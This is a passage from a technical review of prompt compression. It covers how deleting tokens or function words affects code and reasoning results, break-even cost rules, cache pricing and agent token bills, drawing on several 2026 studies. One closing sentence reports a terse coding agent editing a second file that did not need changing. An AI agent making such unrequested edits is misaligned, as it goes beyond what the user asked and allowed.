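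For code, one nearly complete example can work better than several heavily shortened ones. *CODEPROMPTZIP* (2025) describes a tool that deletes tokens of any kind from code examples to fit more of them into a prompt. When the model had to write a check for a software test, one example with 10% of its tokens removed gave better results than three with 70% removed, within the same 500-token budget. Jiang and colleagues likewise found in their tests of LLMLingua that one complete worked example did nearly as well as eight.

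### Code and step-by-step reasoning

Johnson (2026) argues in *The Perplexity Paradox* that prompts asking for code can safely lose up to 40% of their tokens, while results on prompts that call for step-by-step reasoning get gradually worse from the start. The claim comes from 2,650 trials in Johnson's earlier article, *Compress or Route?*, where code quality held down to a retention rate *r* of 0.6 and fell sharply below it. Johnson apparently compressed the prompts with LLMLingua-2, which deletes tokens of any kind, so these limits don't show how many function words a prompt can lose.

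The later paper tests the claim again, but its own results don't support it. The first two columns show scores for code and reasoning prompts of matched length, where 1 is the quality from the full prompt. The last column covers 1,800 trials of Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems described in English.

| Tokens kept | Code, matched length | Reasoning, matched length | MBPP problems solved |
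|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.7% |
| 70% | not reported | 0.88 | 42.7% |
| 60% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 32.3% |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.35 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 3.7% |

No level of compression was safe on MBPP. The models solved 22% fewer problems with 70% of the tokens and 41% fewer with 60%. Johnson says that these results confirm the threshold, but says elsewhere in the paper that the decline is roughly linear. In the matched comparison, the sudden collapse was in reasoning, between 50% and 40% of the tokens. Reasoning also scored higher with 60% of the tokens than with 70%, which suggests that the scores are noisy.

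The recommended limits vary as well. In their summary of the research, Johnson and Lee (2026, *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration*) give thresholds of 0.55 for code, 0.70 for reasoning and 0.65 for a mixture of the two. The program proposed in *The Perplexity Paradox* uses 0.65, 0.80 and 0.72 respectively. Anyone who wants a setting for a particular task will have to measure it.

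Much of the loss on MBPP came from dropping the function's signature (its name and inputs) from the prompt. At the strongest settings, 86% of the failures were name errors, which occur when a test calls a function that the program doesn't define under that name. The model may have written a working function under a different name. When Johnson added the signature back to the shortened prompts, the share of problems solved rose from 5.3% to 39.3%. A developer could get most of that gain by leaving the signature line intact when shortening a prompt.

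Johnson attributes the difference between code and mathematics to perplexity. Python keywords such as "def" are rare in ordinary text, so a scoring model gives them high perplexity and a compression tool keeps them. Numbers fit smoothly into a sentence, so the tool deletes them. In a sample of 723 tokens, mean perplexity was 928,636 for Python keywords, 11,697 for content words, 9,195 for numbers and 1,652 for stop words. A few extreme values dominate these means, but their order suggests that a perplexity-based tool would delete most stop words before the numbers. LLMLingua-2 doesn't use perplexity, though, and the name errors show that compression removed the decisive part of the code prompts.

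Real code files contain less text that can be deleted. Kummer and colleagues found that LLMLingua-2 shortened the files in one LongBench code-completion task by a factor of only 1.4, and that compression added delay without improving the results. In another task, the scores held up only because the tool shortened the surrounding snippets and left the code to be completed unchanged.

### System prompts and instructions to agents

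A system prompt is an obvious candidate for shortening because it is sent with every request, and tools such as caveman-compress already shorten the similar notes that coding agents load. But there are few tests of whether a model still obeys the shortened rules. Raiyan and colleagues say they did not test instruction-following. They advise against using their method on prompts whose correctness or safety depends on every constraint, because a single score per token doesn't distinguish a negation or a limit from padding.

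A system prompt may be as long as a report, but it usually states each of its rules only once, which makes it more like a collection of short questions. If a prompt has 50 rules and shortening it has an independent 2% chance of damaging each one, the chance that all 50 are undamaged is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Testing may miss the damage, because a rule that applies in one conversation out of a hundred will come up only about once in a test of 100 typical conversations.

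The worked-example experiment shows how a test can miss such a loss. In the shortened prompt that Alfageeh and colleagues print, the program also removed the surrounding instructions, including the one that forbids extra explanation. The output stayed the same on the two inputs they checked, but the model might still add an explanation on others.

Johnson and Lee come closest to a test on real instructions. They took 1,199 instructions that software agents had written for one another, most a few hundred tokens or shorter, and deleted tokens of any kind. They measured cost and how similar Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers were to its answers to the uncompressed instructions. Like Chokshi's scores, similarity doesn't measure whether the model followed an instruction.

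## What deletion saves once output and caching are counted

Johnson and Lee also recorded what each request cost, which few researchers in this field have done. They list nine earlier papers on making language models cheaper to use, none of which measured whether the answers changed length. When output costs five times as much as input, a slightly longer answer can cancel the savings from deletion.

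### The break-even rule

Let *I* be the number of input tokens, *O* the number of output tokens in the answer to the full prompt, and ρ (rho) the price of an output token divided by the price of an input token. Measured in input tokens, the full exchange costs *I* + ρ*O*. Deletion leaves *rI* input tokens, and the answer becomes *e* × *O* tokens long, where *e* is the output expansion. Deletion lowers the bill only if

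rI + ρeO < I + ρO

which rearranges to

e < 1 + (1 − r) × I / (ρ × O)

The longer the prompt is compared with its answer, the more the answer can grow before deletion loses money.

*CAVEWOMAN* includes a case where even slightly longer answers cancel the saving. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered everyday-knowledge questions, first written in full and then with articles, prepositions, conjunctions and modal verbs deleted. Deletion cut the average input by 9.2 tokens, from 62.8 to 53.6. The answers to the full questions averaged 170.3 tokens, which cost as much as 851.5 input tokens. The break-even point was therefore 1 + 9.2/851.5, or about 1.011, which allowed the average answer to grow by less than two tokens. It grew by 22 tokens, to 192.4, and the total cost rose by 11%.

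For the opposite case, suppose a 20,000-token document gets a 400-token answer and the user deletes 30% of the document. If the provider charges the full price for the document, the answer could grow to four times its length before the saving disappeared. If the provider has the document in its cache and charges a tenth of the price, the answer could grow to only 1.3 times its length. The table also shows the lower cache prices of some newer models. It gives all bills in input tokens and keeps the answer at its original length.

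| Price of the document's tokens | Bill before | Bill after | Saving | Break-even expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 22,000 | 16,000 | 27% | 4.0 |
| 10% of full price | 4,000 | 3,400 | 15% | 1.3 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 2,700 | 10% | 1.15 |
| 2.5% | 2,500 | 2,350 | 6% | 1.075 |

*O* has to include any hidden reasoning. When GPT-5.4 answered full questions about short passages in *CAVEWOMAN*, its visible answers averaged about 56 tokens, but the bill implied about 198 output tokens. A developer who counted only the visible answer would overestimate the room for output growth by a factor of 3.5.

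### Costs on short questions

The next table gives *CAVEWOMAN*'s cost results for its four commercial models at level 1, the mildest deletion, averaged over the five sets of questions.

| Model | Change in cost | Change in output tokens | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.6% | +0.1 | −15.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +3.1% | +9.9 | −15.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +5.1% | +12.9 | −15.7 |
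| GPT-5.4 | +15.4% | +18.0 | −15.3 |

Deletion raised cost by about 5% on average across the four models, though GPT-4o got slightly cheaper because its answers stayed the same length. The paper's summary calls deletion a "strict lose-lose" that raises cost by about 15%, but that figure is for the model with the largest increase.

The size of GPT-5.4's cost increase depends on the ratio of its output price to its input price. The researchers used a ratio of eight, while the cost analysis on GitHub Gist gives six. At six, 18 extra output tokens would still cost as much as 108 input tokens, far more than the 15 that deletion saved.

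On the worst set of questions, cost rose 1.8-fold at level 1 and about 2.7-fold at stricter levels. Cost can rise that much only when the original answers are short. From level 2 on, the models could write at most 200 tokens, so for cost to rise 2.7-fold, at least one model must have answered the full questions in under 75 tokens on average.

Strict deletion also looks cheaper than it is because the limit on answer length falls as more words are deleted. Haiku's bill for the everyday-knowledge questions was 3.4% higher than with the original prompts at level 2, but 15.8% lower at level 3 and 85.1% lower at level 4, where the model could write only 20 tokens and almost never got the answer right. The limit had already fallen from 400 tokens to 300 at level 1, so answers might have grown more if it had stayed at 400.

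Deletion can also lower the total bill while raising the cost of each correct answer. GPT-4o solved 17% fewer school mathematics problems at level 1 than with the full questions. If its bill for those problems fell by the average 2.6%, each correct answer cost about 18% more.

### A trial on real instructions

Shortening did much better in Johnson and Lee's production trial (March 2026). They randomly assigned each of 1,199 instructions from Plexor, a system of software agents, to one of six versions. One version left the instruction unchanged, and three kept 80%, 50% or 20% of it. The other two kept about half, but the "adaptive" version cut most where the text used the least varied characters, and the "recency" version cut most from the opening and least from the end.

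The account ran out of credit during the trial, so only 358 requests succeeded, about 60 per version. The shortest third of the instructions got an answer 69% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the longest third.

| Version | Input tokens | Output tokens | Change in cost | Similarity to the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 107 | 916 | none | not applicable |
| r = 0.8 | 88 | 788 | −14.1% | 0.764 |
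| r = 0.5 | 61 | 664 | −27.9% | 0.724 |
| r = 0.2 | 40 | 946 | +1.8% | 0.623 |
| Adaptive | 74 | 786 | −14.5% | 0.758 |
| Recency | 65 | 704 | −23.5% | 0.728 |

Shorter answers account for about 96% of the 27.9% saving. At *r* = 0.5 the input fell by 46 tokens, while the output fell by 252 tokens, which cost as much as 1,260 input tokens. If the answers had stayed the same length, removing the entire prompt would have cut the bill by only 2.3%.

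The reason the answers got shorter is less clear. Johnson and Lee suggest that mild shortening makes a prompt clearer by removing boilerplate, while severe shortening makes it ambiguous, so the model hedges and lists alternatives. In the version with 20% kept, 12 answers ran past 1,200 tokens. Many of the instructions that produced them had lost a reference to an earlier task or part of a numbered list.

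A less favourable explanation is that the model had less to do when it received only half an instruction. The program cut text at word boundaries until the instruction reached the target length, without singling out function words, so a request for a function, its tests and its documentation could easily have lost the tests. The similarity scores are consistent with this, although nobody checked whether the answers did what was originally requested. Only 13% of the answers at *r* = 0.5 reached 0.85, the score the researchers had decided in advance would count as preserving the answer. No version met their goal of saving at least 30% with an average similarity of at least 0.85.

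Chance also played a large part, because each version got different instructions and the answers varied greatly in length. For *r* = 0.2, the 95% confidence interval for the output expansion was 0.70 to 1.44, so the answers could plausibly have shrunk by 30% or grown by 44%. The main trial reversed two results from a pilot with 30 instructions, in which *r* = 0.2 was the cheapest version, with answers of 161 tokens compared with 609 for the unchanged prompts, and *r* = 0.8 raised the cost by 32%.

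Warren Johnson, the first author, works at Plexor Labs, the company whose system supplied the instructions. The paper describes the company as a non-commercial research group but discloses that it may later commercialize related research. In the trial's favour, the researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data, published the data and reported the goals they missed.

### Why answers grow in some tests and shrink in others

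A companion study, *Compression Method Matters* (Johnson, 2026), examined output length in 5,400 requests to three models. The prompts were school mathematics problems from GSM8K and programming problems from MBPP and HumanEval, which Johnson shortened by keeping only the first words of each. The table compares full prompts with those cut to 30% of their length.

| Model | Output tokens, full prompt | Output tokens, r = 0.3 | Output expansion |
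|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1 | 52.4 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Large | 41.2 | 198.7 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 34.3 | 611.9 | 17.8 |

DeepSeek's answers grew 56-fold on MBPP and 5-fold on HumanEval. An MBPP prompt opens with a standard sentence and states the task in the middle, so the first 30% reads only "Write a Python function to solve". With the task missing, the model wrote general code and explanations, reaching the 1,024-token limit in 74% of cases. A HumanEval prompt starts with the function's name and inputs, which usually remain.

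The 56-fold figure also calls for caution because at least one of the paper's related numbers must be wrong. With a limit of 1,024 tokens and a mean of 1,020, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, can't exceed about 61, but the paper gives 99.

GPT-4o-mini's results are more useful for anyone considering mild shortening. With 70% of the prompt kept, its answers grew by 8 to 12% on the three sets of problems. If output costs five times as much as input, the break-even growth was 7 to 14%, so the total cost stayed about the same. With 50% kept, the answers grew by 26 to 52%, about twice the break-even growth on every set.

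These studies differ in several ways that affect answer length, and the method matters most for function-word deletion. Removing the NLTK stop words from an MBPP prompt would leave the task in place ("Write function add two numbers"), so it shouldn't cause growth in output like DeepSeek's. But it would turn "Only provide the code" into "provide code", and without "only" the model may add an explanation, which the user pays for at the output rate.

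The effect on answer length also depends on the task. A multiple-choice question needs only one letter, so any extra text about a garbled question makes the answer longer. An instruction to build something needs an answer as long as the work it describes, so losing part of the instruction can shorten the answer. The setup can also reverse the effect for the same kind of task. In an earlier pilot, Johnson found that cutting HumanEval prompts to 30% of their length shortened DeepSeek's answers from 123 tokens to 68. In the later study, which used a different system prompt, answers to the full prompts averaged only 25 tokens, and cutting the prompts made the answers longer.

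All these prompts were short, averaging under 120 tokens, which also exaggerates the effect of answer length on the bill. None of the three studies tested a long document with a short answer, the case in which the break-even rule favours deletion. When Defra shortened the material in the middle of its prompts, GPT-4 wrote longer answers, but the test used ten prompts, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

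The growth in output need not be proportional to anything in the prompt. If the 400-token answer about the 20,000-token document grew by 18 tokens, the largest average increase in *CAVEWOMAN*, the extra output would cost as much as 90 full-price input tokens. Deleting 30% of the document would save the equivalent of 6,000 such tokens at full price, 600 at the 10% cache price and 150 at the 2.5% price. Deletion would still save money in all three cases, though only a little in the last.

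### What the providers charge

Across the current Claude, GPT and Gemini models, output costs five times as much as input, so ρ = 5 is a good default. Cache discounts vary more. Prices in this table are in US dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Output | Cached input | Cached price as a share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | 5% |
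| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | 10% |
| Gemini 4 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December 2026 | $0.75 | $3.75 | $0.075 | 10% |

The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and the GPT-6 prices from OpenAI. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI's *Flagship models* also lists output at five times the input price, but cached input at 5% of the input price. The Gemini 4 prices come from Google Cloud. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) gives the same input and output prices for Gemini 4 Argon from 1 December, after a month at half price. The Gemini 3.8 Flash prices come from Google, which will double them on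 1 January 2027.

The newest Claude and GPT models have the largest cache discounts, so deleting words from cached text saves less with each generation. Cached input costs 10% of the normal input price on older Claude models, 5% on Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Fable 5.2.

Some price lists also have a length threshold, and a small deletion that brings a prompt under it saves a lot. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token for requests with more than 100,000 input tokens, and the higher price applies to the whole request. A 110,000-token prompt costs 5.5 cents. Deleting only articles and auxiliary verbs, which removed 12% of the tokens in Chokshi's tests, would cut it to about 97,000 tokens and just under 1 cent, and the answer would also cost a fifth as much. OpenAI also charges twice as much for GPT-6 Astra's input in its "long context" category.

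For work that can wait, providers offer discounts that don't require changing the prompt. Anthropic halves the price of both input and output for batched requests. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests on several models if the customer can wait up to two hours, and 40% off for up to eight hours. Stop-word deletion removed about 30% of the input in Chokshi's tests and saves nothing on the output, so a 50% batch discount saves more than deletion would, even on a request with no output.

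### Changing a cached prompt

Many requests begin with the same text. With caching, the provider stores the internal vectors that the model computed for that text and reuses them when a later request starts with exactly the same tokens. Each token's vectors depend on the tokens before it, so if one word near the beginning changes, the provider has to process everything after it again, at full price or more.

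Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour. Suppose a developer replaces a cached 20,000-token prompt with a 14,000-token version. Storing the new version for five minutes costs the same as 17,500 input tokens. Rereading the old one would have cost 2,000 at the 10% rate, so the switch costs an extra 15,500. Each later request saves 600, so the developer recovers the extra cost after 26 requests. At the 5% rate it takes 55 requests, and at 2.5% it takes 114.

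Switching costs nothing extra once the cache has expired, because the developer has to pay to store one version or the other anyway. Storing the short version immediately saves the equivalent of 7,500 tokens. A developer should therefore shorten a system prompt between sessions rather than during one.

Shortening the text differently for every request is much worse, because the provider can never reuse the cache. A tool such as LongLLMLingua, which uses the user's question to decide which words to keep, produces a new version of the document for each question. At *r* = 0.7, each question about the 20,000-token document would require 14,000 input tokens at the ordinary price, while rereading the full document from the cache would cost as much as 2,000. To match the cache at the 10% rate, the tool would have to delete 90% of the document.

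A stop-word list doesn't have this problem, because it always turns the same text into the same shorter text. If a program applies the list to each message once, before first sending it to the model, the earlier part of the conversation never changes. A program that shortens old messages further at every turn would break the cache every time.

### What agents pay for

An agent such as Claude Code resends the whole conversation, including the files and program output it has read, at every step of a task. The provider therefore bills mostly for text it has already processed.

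Ward (2026), in *Your prompt is 3% of the tokens*, measured one run of an agent that plans software work. Prices are given in input tokens, and one output token costs as much as five input tokens.

| Part of the bill | Tokens | Cost in input tokens | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 39,003 | 39,003 | 2% |
| Storing text in the cache | 1,172,979 | 1,466,224 | 58% |
| Rereading cached text | 8,697,896 | 869,790 | 34% |
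| Output | 29,957 | 149,785 | 6% |

The model read about 330 times as many tokens as it wrote, and 92% of the cost came from storing and rereading cached text. Without caching, the input alone would have cost about 9.9 million tokens, roughly four times the total bill with caching. These figures come from a single run on Ward's setup, so the shares will differ elsewhere.

With so little output, an agent's answers can get much longer and still meet the break-even rule. It is harder to find function words to delete, because much of the text in Ward's run came from Jira, a program for tracking software tasks, and not from prompts the team had typed. Ward had a second agent read each Jira record and pass on only a short summary, which was stored for reuse. On a rerun of the same task, the cost of storing text in the cache fell by 44%, though part of the drop was luck because the second run also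 needed fewer rounds of checking.

The savings from shortening an agent's standing instructions can still add up, because the agent rereads them at every step. In a session of 42 requests, a token at the start of the conversation costs 1.25 times the normal input price to store in the cache and 0.1 times that price for each of the 41 rereadings, or 5.35 times in total. The caveman-compress command cut five files of notes by 2,060 tokens. If such a session with Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded all five, the shorter versions would save the equivalent of about 11,000 input tokens, or 1.1 cents.

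Sessions can also be much smaller than Ward's. In Anthropic's example, an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens, 40,000 of them cached, and 15,000 output tokens. The cached text costs 0.8 cents of the 42.8-cent total, so deleting 30% of it would save about a quarter of a cent.

### Terse answers in a coding agent

Telling the model to write less directly reduces output tokens, the more expensive kind, but JetBrains and Cavaglione (2026) both found that in a coding agent this saves far less than the advertised 65%. In *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks*, Cavaglione ran Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 on real software problems, once normally and once with the Caveman instructions. On the 92 problems that finished in both runs, the instructions cut output tokens by 14% and cost by 12%. The agent solved 83 problems with the instructions and 86 without, a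 difference that could easily be chance.

Only 13% of the agent's normal output was prose that the instructions could shorten. The average run became nearly 5 cents cheaper, but only about 1 cent of that came from using 2,100 fewer output tokens. Most of the saving must have come from reading less context, as the agent took 39 turns on average instead of 42. The number of turns also varied by chance, and the terse agent used more output tokens than the normal one on about a third of the problems. In the worst case, it solved the problem, then searched the rest of the code and edited a second file that didn't need changing, which doubled its output.
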